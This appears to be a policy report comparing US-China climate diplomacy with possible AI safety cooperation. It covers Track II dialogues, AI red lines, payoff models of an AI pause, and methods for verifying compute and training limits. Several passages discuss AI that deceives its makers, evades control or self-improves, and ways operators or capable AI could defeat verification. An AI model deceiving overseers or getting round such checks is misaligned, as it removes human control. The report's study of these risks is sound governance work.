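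A delay of some weeks would not be unusual. The climate working group that Kerry and Xie announced at Glasgow took two and a half years to meet in Washington, and the suspension caused only part of that delay. But delay is riskier for an incident channel than for a group that plans joint projects, because an accident could happen before anyone has agreed on whom to call. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the trade truce will also need their attention.

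## Scientist channels in climate and in AI

The two governments have yet to report a first round of their AI dialogue, but American and Chinese experts have been meeting to discuss AI risks since 2019. Researchers from the two countries have worked together for much longer in climate and other sciences, including through joint laboratory work, joint assessments of the evidence and unofficial talks. Researchers can meet without waiting for a summit, but they cannot commit their governments to anything, so the effect of their work depends largely on whether officials take it up.

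### The 1979 science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, and the US government saw it partly as a way to counter Soviet influence. The agreement does not require any particular research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it sets general terms, such as making results public, while about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements cover the actual work, in fields from farming to nuclear safety.

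CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits this cooperation with a decades-long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with flu monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine. Critics point to reports, noted by the Congressional Research Service, that China withheld flu strains the United States needed for its vaccines. They also point out that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States.

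The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years, though talks over intellectual property interrupted this pattern between 2016 and 2018, according to the 21st Century China Center's *From Collaboration to Controversy*. When the next renewal came due in 2023, the governments extended the agreement twice by six months, let it lapse in August 2024, and renewed it on 13 December, five weeks before Biden left office. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) says the new term is backdated to the August lapse, so it runs until August 2029.

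The renewed agreement is much narrower. In their CSIS article, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy describe three main changes, all of which the Americans wanted. The agreement now covers only work between governments in the natural sciences, whereas the old text also encouraged cooperation between universities. Each side promises not to arbitrarily detain or intimidate the other's researchers or stop them from leaving the country. An annex deals with exchanging government data, which has become harder since China passed a data security law in 2021.

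A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement was limited to basic research of mutual benefit, such as earthquake sensor data. The department added that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". The US government counts AI among these technologies, so American agencies would struggle to use the agreement for joint work on AI safety. The agreement might still help indirectly, as a sign that both governments accept some scientific contact.

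### The Clean Energy Research Center

Obama and Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center in November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen summit. The two governments agreed to do research together when they could not agree on emissions targets. They planned to spend $150 million over the first five years, with each country and its partners providing half. The first three subjects were cleaner vehicles, energy-efficient buildings, and coal technology, including carbon capture.

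The center was a ten-year programme of the US Department of Energy and China's science ministry. It involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and industry. Because companies took part, the partners wrote plans in advance for who would own and license any inventions.

These plans did not end the argument over who gained. Officials from both countries praised the center's technical advances, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model project. But according to the Congressional Research Service, some American companies and other interested parties complained that the center had ignored concerns about sharing basic American technology and had helped Chinese competitors, particularly in electric vehicles. Both the center's supporters and its critics had an interest in how it was judged. The number of participants is also weak evidence of what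 they achieved, and China's success in electric cars had larger causes, including subsidies and a huge home market. The governments did not replace the center when its term ended.

If the critics were right, American companies lost sales, but the climate may have benefited. A cheap Chinese electric car reduces emissions wherever it replaces a petrol one. A similar leak from joint AI research could be worse than a commercial loss, because it might spread the capability the researchers were trying to control.

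### The climate panel and its AI counterparts

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Volunteer scientists review published evidence and write its long reports, but the IPCC does no research of its own. Government delegates then have to agree on every sentence of a short summary, with the authors in the room to reject any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. For the 2007 report, Susan Solomon of the United States and Qin Dahe of China co-led the group that assessed the physical science.

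Line-by-line approval is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in negotiations. However, delegates can also remove what they find inconvenient. In Berlin in 2014, seven months before the Beijing announcement, they deleted figures from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income, although nobody had shown the data to be wrong. Some governments feared that the groupings would be used against them in the talks on differentiation. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

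In February 2025, the panel met in Hangzhou to agree on the outlines of its next major reports, and the United States sent no delegation. Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and a co-leader of one of the panel's three working groups, did not attend, and NASA ended the contract for her group's support staff. In January 2026, Trump ordered a full withdrawal from the panel.

His administration also cut back climate assessment at home. In April 2025 it ended funding for the programme that produces the US National Climate Assessment and dismissed the next edition's authors, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The programme's new director is a critic of mainstream climate science. The IPCC has continued without the United States, but the two largest emitters no longer approve the same summary.

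The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the authors decide what to write.

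The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending policies. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections.

Both AI bodies can work much faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments come out every six or seven years. That would be too slow for frontier AI, where a report can be out of date within months. But they are faster because they leave out the approval session, so neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed their findings sentence by sentence. If the two governments disagreed about whether a model's behaviour was dangerous, one could cite the AI report and the other could reply that it had never agreed to it.

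### The unofficial AI dialogues

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. The longest-running US-China one on AI began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing convene it, with money from two private foundations, and have held twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li. The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms in national security that gives the American and Chinese definitions side by side. The organisers published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

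The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has brought together leading scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023, starting at Ditchley Park in England. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the early statements. At the first meeting, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for governments to define "clear red lines" and for any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

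The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, named five such lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive their makers. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Bengio. They cited the scientific and government contacts that helped prevent nuclear war as a precedent. Later meetings took place in Venice, Shanghai and London. In Venice the scientists recommended joint research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they discussed AI systems that deceive people.

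The agreement among these scientists is real, but it may not reflect what other scientists think, because the organisers choose whom to invite and people who think the dangers exaggerated have less reason to come. Wasil and Durgin found similar fears in official and academic documents from both countries, including a Chinese standard that tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are.

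Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more scientists and engineers in the unofficial talks. They work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with a centre for arms control monitoring, and they propose that laboratories like theirs help run the meetings. This would bring in people who know how to check a rival's claims. It might also make Chinese participants more cautious, since they would be talking to employees of the American weapons programme.

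### What rivals can study together

The complaint about the Clean Energy Research Center is more serious for AI, because research meant to make a system safer can also make it more capable. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes them more useful, and a government could use it to train models in its own ideology.

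Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this problem by asking four questions about each area of research. They asked whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere and whether it would help the rival catch up. They also asked whether it would expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, and whether it would let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

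They applied these questions to four areas. Verification research looks for ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written rules and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
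|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification scores well because it mostly confirms something a country has already said about itself. The researchers compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn how its security works. A partner could also build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools, so the researchers suggest developing them in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

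Evaluations are riskier because a good test often includes ways of getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a way to measure progress. And writing a test on biological weapons takes specialist knowledge that a government would not want to share.

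In the official talks, Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which fall in one of the two harder areas. Some testing work still looks fairly safe, such as checking whether a model scored well only because it had seen the questions during training. The incident channel falls in the easiest area, protocols, where Bucknall and colleagues place incident reporting. They propose a common definition of an AI incident and rules on which cases to report, to whom and with what information. The governments left much the same questions open in September.

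The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers did not weigh the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a low-risk subject could also have little value. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might well rate data centre inspections as far more intrusive than they did. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues and has an interest in finding subjects that rivals can discuss.

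RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests starting with risk management and incident reporting, and avoiding technical subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The main purpose of interpretability is to check whether systems are safe, but some discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips.

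Both works draw on the history of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. But Washington did not share them with Pakistan, partly because it feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, a military with a more reliable AI system might be tempted to use it where it is still not reliable enough.

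RAND responds to the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway by arguing that even a few months' lead could matter. That is a fair argument for keeping the best techniques secret, but it is weaker for methods that American researchers have already published. RAND also notes that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it when the article appeared.

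The article also offers a historical reason to talk early. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before they discussed the locks, whereas a lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. If a government waits for a crisis, its experts may not know whom to call.

### Are AI research ties sturdier than climate ties?

Li argues that scientist channels in AI are less vulnerable to political change than climate cooperation was. Climate cooperation depended on presidents and on Kerry and Xie, so it shrank when leaders withdrew their support. AI researchers never had that support, so they could not lose it. Private foundations pay for their meetings, and universities and independent organisations host them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through a pandemic, a trade war, the Taiwan crisis and two changes of American president.

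The dialogue has an impressive record, but the comparison is uneven because it matches official climate talks with unofficial AI talks. Comparing official channels with official ones, and unofficial with unofficial, leads to a different conclusion.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Ended under Trump, resumed in 2021, suspended for three months in 2022 | One round in May 2024, no second round under Biden, revived by Trump and Xi in 2026 |
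| Unofficial talks | Met in 2020 under Trump; exchanges continued during the 2022 suspension, according to Xie | Brookings and Tsinghua since 2019; AI safety scientists since 2023 |

In both fields, official talks depended on the leaders, while unofficial ones kept going. The Asia Society held its climate meetings in 2020, when the Trump administration had no interest in the subject. The difference that China Focus describes in its essay is mostly between official and unofficial contact. China Focus also doubted that a government framework for AI cooperation would emerge under Trump, but he and Xi established one within months.

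Unofficial talks also last partly because they require little of anyone. No government has to change a policy because a group of professors signed a statement, so governments have little reason to stop the talks. Joint research is easier to disrupt because it needs money, visas, data and permission from employers.

American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Across all sciences, however, US-China joint publications have fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese origin. CSIS cites research that found a broad loss of scientific productivity,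 including in fields unrelated to national security.

The restrictions tightened in 2026. On 8 July the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of basic research, announced that it would bar researchers from using its grants to work with organisations on certain government lists. Leading researchers on a grant will also be unable to hold a post at a listed organisation or take its money, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. AIP wrote that the lists include some Chinese universities, but according to a news report carried in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, they cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

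A proposed White House rule would in effect extend a 2011 ban on using NASA money for joint projects with China to all federal agencies, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Political appointees would also have the final say on grants. The public submitted nearly half a million comments, and the Post found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 were negative. Congress delayed the rule from October to December 2026. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, reports physicists' fears that the rule could exclude Americans from large international experiments.

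These rules would not end a privately funded dialogue, and many AI safety researchers work for companies or charities that need no federal grant. But the rules could stop an American professor from using public money to test a verification method with colleagues at a listed Chinese university. Verification needs such joint work more than the other subjects that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable, because each country would have to trust the resulting tools.

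Chinese participants depend on their government in another way. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which gave foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. Its members include agencies with direct government ties, so they may have more influence on policy than American academics do. But their foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether a researcher is giving a personal view or an official position, and Beijing could presumably end their participation.

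### What the scientists changed

Scientists gave the climate negotiators facts that both governments had formally accepted. At Copenhagen, American and Chinese leaders argued bitterly about targets and inspections, but not about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Yet nearly 20 years after the IPCC's first report, the agreed science had not resolved how to divide the work. Studies of a single country, such as the MIT and Tsinghua projections for China, were probably more useful in the bargaining.

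CFC-11, which was already illegal, is still the clearest case of scientists influencing what a government did. AI researchers have had no comparable success between the US and China, partly because there is no agreed rule that a model could break.

The AI scientists have produced more shared language than shared facts. Experts in both countries can now discuss the same five red lines and use a glossary to check what the other side means by a term. Little of this seems to have reached the negotiators. Two years after Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossary, the governments could not agree on one name for their dialogue. China Focus had already complained that there was no procedure for passing the definitions to the American agency that writes technical standards.

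Personal trust has mattered in climate diplomacy when the people who built it later held office. Podesta met Xie in the unofficial talks of 2020 and became the American envoy in 2024. Some of the AI scientists advise their governments, but economic officials run the American side of the current talks. According to China Focus, the experts in Washington who attend the dialogues tend not to be the ones who brief Congress on competition with China.

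It is even harder to show that the AI scientists changed a government's position. The subjects the Americans raised in New York, including cyberattacks and misbehaving AI agents, overlap with the scientists' red lines from Beijing. But Bessent attributed the new interest in talks to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The scientists had warned of such capabilities two years earlier, and the Trump administration acted when an American company had built a model with them.

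## How AI risk differs from climate as a bargaining problem

A country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Pausing AI development alone might also give a rival a military and commercial lead. This difference in incentives is probably the most important one between the two problems.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that cutting emissions costs a country 3 and gives each of two countries a benefit of 2. If both cut, each gets 4 in benefits at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one cuts, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each country therefore does better by not cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 although both would prefer 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

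Suppose a country that cuts emissions also receives a private gain of 2, such as cleaner air or a new industry. If the other country cuts too, it gets 3 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If the other country doesn't, it gets 1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. Each country is therefore better off cutting, even without a promise from the other. This version fits China's recent record better than the one without a private gain, because China kept building solar and wind power through both US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement.

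Suppose a side that pauses AI loses 1, but its pause gives each side 2 by reducing the shared danger. If only one side pauses, it also loses an advantage worth 6 to its rival.

| What the two countries do | Climate | Climate with private gain | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 1 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One shows restraint alone | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| The other continues as before | 2 | 2 | 8 |
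| Neither shows restraint | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

A joint pause is a better bargain here than a joint emissions cut would be without the private gain. Without the shift of 6, each side would even pause on its own, because it would lose 1 and gain 2. The fear of falling behind therefore causes the whole problem, and any shift larger than 1 is enough. This may be why public opinion has so little effect. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but still concludes that slowing down alone doesn't work.

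The example treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead in AI. Climate negotiators handled inequality by giving poorer countries more time, as in the Kigali Amendment. In an AI pause, giving China more time would let it catch up, and Washington would be unlikely to agree to that. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, which Beijing would dislike.

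### Patience and the speed of detection

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a cheater may lose future cooperation. Suppose each country shows restraint until it discovers that the other has cheated, then abandons restraint for good. Let R be the payoff from joint restraint, T the cheater's payoff and k the number of rounds before detection. The discount factor d measures patience. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today.

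A country that keeps its promise gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A country that cheats gets T for k rounds and 0 after that, which is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when d^k ≥ (T − R)/T. The right-hand side is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 for climate without the private gain and (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625 for the AI pause.

| Rounds before detection | Patience needed, climate | Patience needed, AI pause |
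|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Slow detection makes both agreements fragile. If a round lasts a year, the last row corresponds to the roughly six years scientists took to locate the CFC-11 emissions.

The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the agreement ends for some other reason. If there is a one in four chance each round that a new president will abandon the deal, d cannot exceed 0.75, however patient the government is. If cheating takes two rounds to detect, the climate deal could survive that risk but the AI pause could not. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice, so Chinese negotiators would be sensible to account for this risk.

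Rounds are also much shorter in AI. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide built up over more than a century, so a year of cheating adds little and a later government can partly make up for it. AI companies can replace their best models several times in the two and a half years that the Glasgow working group took to meet in Washington. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that AI will soon be able to train a more powerful successor by itself, which some people expect as early as next summer. If they are right, a violation that takes a year to detect may be over before anyone responds.

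### When one lead is decisive

The formula assumes that a country that has been cheated can resume competing and bring both sides back to 0. That is roughly true of emissions, but it would be false for AI if a system improved itself so quickly that the rival never caught up, or gave its owner a way to disable the rival's defences. The cheater would then get 8 in every later round, compared with 3 for restraint, so cheating would always be the better choice. A more patient government would have even more reason to cheat, because it would care more about a permanent lead.

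An agreement would then have to stop the violation before it succeeded, since punishment afterwards would be useless. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and the agreement would centre on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

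Nobody knows whether any lead would be decisive. Chinese companies have kept competing from behind, which is some evidence that a lead isn't decisive, but human researchers did most of the work during those years. An uncontrolled system could also harm the country that built it, which would make its lead worth much less than 6.

Governments are less willing to risk limiting AI because it has military value. An army loses little when its country closes a coal plant, but restricting an AI model that writes software for a bank may also deprive the army of a tool for finding weaknesses in an enemy's network. The two governments can still restrict particular uses, as Trump and Xi apparently did for major military actions. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

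### Testing that pays for itself

Testing models for misuse before release is closer to the climate case that counts cleaner air as a benefit. Suppose a country's tests cost it 2 and make each country safer by 1, because criminals can attack either country with a model from the other. The country that tests gains a further 2, since its own networks are less exposed and cautious customers trust its products. If both countries test, each gets 2. If only one does, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get 0. Each country is therefore better off by 1 if it tests, whether or not the other does.

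This holds only while the tests are quick. If they delayed a release long enough to shift more than 1 to the rival, each side would be tempted to skip them. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University addresses a related concern in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that stronger safeguards need not weaken a model's general capabilities.

Companies' behaviour is some evidence that testing can be worthwhile. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student prize essay, notes that the three major American laboratories publish some results on whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that leading Chinese laboratories have signed a voluntary pledge to do something similar. But a company that tests voluntarily can choose easy tests, or relax them when a competitor is about to release a better model.

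Each government can test its own country's models without sharing its methods with the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants them to share approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. Sharing could improve both countries' tests, but Bucknall and colleagues warned that a test for a dangerous skill can also help someone develop that skill.

### Fewer companies, less agreement on the danger

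AI negotiators have one clear advantage over climate negotiators because their agreements would have to reach far fewer parties than the millions of factories, vehicles and buildings that climate agreements had to cover. According to China Focus, the two countries together have perhaps two dozen organisations at the AI frontier, compared with the 50,000 exporters who found ways around American trade controls. That number is small enough that a government could summon the head of each organisation individually.

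The essay overstates how closely each of these laboratories is tied to the state. It also mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company asked for guarantees about military use, so an American laboratory and its government can disagree sharply. The companies also have much to lose from a pause. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. American chemical companies backed the Kigali Amendment because they could sell substitutes for HFCs, but an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more powerful model.

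Still, some in the industry are open to restraint. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, builds such tools and so stands to benefit from that support. Companies would probably accept a slowdown more readily if it also applied to their competitors.

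Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people can copy them and run the model privately. No later agreement can recall those copies, whereas a government can close a coal plant it regrets approving.

There is also less agreement on the science of AI risk. The shared account of warming in the climate talks rested on measurements of the air and oceans, but nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI that way. nacicankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that frontier companies in China mostly do not communicate serious concern about AI risks, though it is unclear whether they disagree about the danger or are just being careful in public. The difference matters because, in the example, a government that believed a pause would make it no safer would lose 1 by joining and gain nothing, so it would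 refuse even if inspectors could verify the deal perfectly.

### What outsiders can see

Fossil fuels are bulky and leave traces in mines, ports and power stations. Trading partners keep their own records, and anyone who knows how much coal a country burned can estimate how much carbon dioxide it released. Official figures can still be wrong for years, as China's undercounted coal was, but burning coal in secret doesn't give a country a sudden military advantage. With AI, there is better evidence of what equipment a country has than of what that equipment is doing.

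| What an agreement might restrict | How outsiders could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records | Owners of many existing chips are unknown |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Sensors, network records, repeating some of the work | An operator may hide or disguise the work |
| Model behaviour | Tests and access to the model | Passing a test doesn't prove that a model is safe |

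Chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory, but finding existing ones is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced too, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

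Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out beside a fairly small building. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

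In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a government trying to hide a site could make it harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

A small site could still break a strict agreement. The lowest ceiling among the compared proposals, from Scher and colleagues, prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. A thousand H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would reach that ceiling in about a month at 40% of full speed. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a ceiling that is adequate today would have to come down over time.

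*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat. Climate negotiators did not face this problem, because power stations cannot help their owners deceive inspectors.

### The state of verification methods

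Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features built into chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Several layers are safer than one because if one method fails, others may still work.

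One difficult task is telling training from inference (running a finished model to answer users). Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to do this from outside the chip by measuring its electric current with a coil. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. He built a detector using recordings of permitted work and no examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within seconds.

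The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The reference recording is a more serious weakness, because if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the "permitted" work, the detector could miss later training without any sign of failure. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what ran on the chip during the recording, which would require much of the access that an external sensor is meant to avoid.

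Other methods check the computation itself. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that records network traffic so that inspectors can repeat some of the work and compare the results. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a still-schematic design for a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips.

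Cryptography can show which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a given answer came from it. These proofs could help check limits on AI development. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they carry an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so inspectors could probably demand them only for a sample of answers. A proof about one answer also does not show what other chips are doing.

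Cloud companies already use chip features that report what software is running, to protect customers who share a machine. A government inspecting its rival would need versions that could resist tampering by a state with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between the commercial features and these stronger ones is large but narrowing.

A more modest approach is to audit companies' reports of how they use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much goes to research, safety work and serving customers, and argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs these figures. Otherwise a company could follow the rules on the chips that auditors see and break them on the others.

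*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work, with detailed logs and a public report every two weeks. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, several times the number in a data centre that satellites can detect. The scheme is also designed for companies and outside auditors, and admitting a foreign government would be harder.

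Negotiators could simplify verification by banning training and allowing only inference from approved models. Checking limits on training is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. For this reason, Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on the simpler approach. Governments may be more willing to accept an agreement that leaves their companies something to develop.

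According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that, for now, a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is crude but fairly easy to check, since a chip without power cannot train anything. It would also cut off the AI that hospitals and banks use, making the loss from pausing far greater than the 1 in the example.

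None of these methods shows that a model will behave safely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, but it finds no comparable measurement for harmful behaviour in AI. A promise to run a particular test is therefore much easier to verify than a promise that the model is safe.

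### Secrecy

More thorough checks usually reveal more sensitive information. A country can show reviewers its fuel statistics without revealing how its power stations work, but an inspector in an AI data centre may see trade secrets and military work. The United States once rejected proposed checks on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The biological weapons treaty has no formal inspections, and the American refusal left it without a good way to detect violations like the Soviet Union's secret programme, which defectors exposed.

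New tools might reduce this conflict by letting one side prove a narrow claim, such as which model is running, without revealing the weights or data. Amodo, in the West, and Dong, at a leading Chinese university, both favour this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. It compares checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and finds that some are more mature than others.

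### Do the differences make the comparison useless?

A sceptic could argue that parallel climate pledges lasted only because cheating brought so little advantage. A rival that missed its target would not become much more powerful, so governments accepted the pledges without inspections. If a false promise about AI could bring a decisive lead, the climate record would be a poor guide, and a dangerous one if it encouraged a government to trust an unverified pledge.

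This objection is right for a pause or a strict limit on training. Such an agreement needs a way to detect violations quickly and stop them before they matter, and the Paris Agreement provides neither. Negotiators would learn more from arms control, although inspections there also depend on political relations. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

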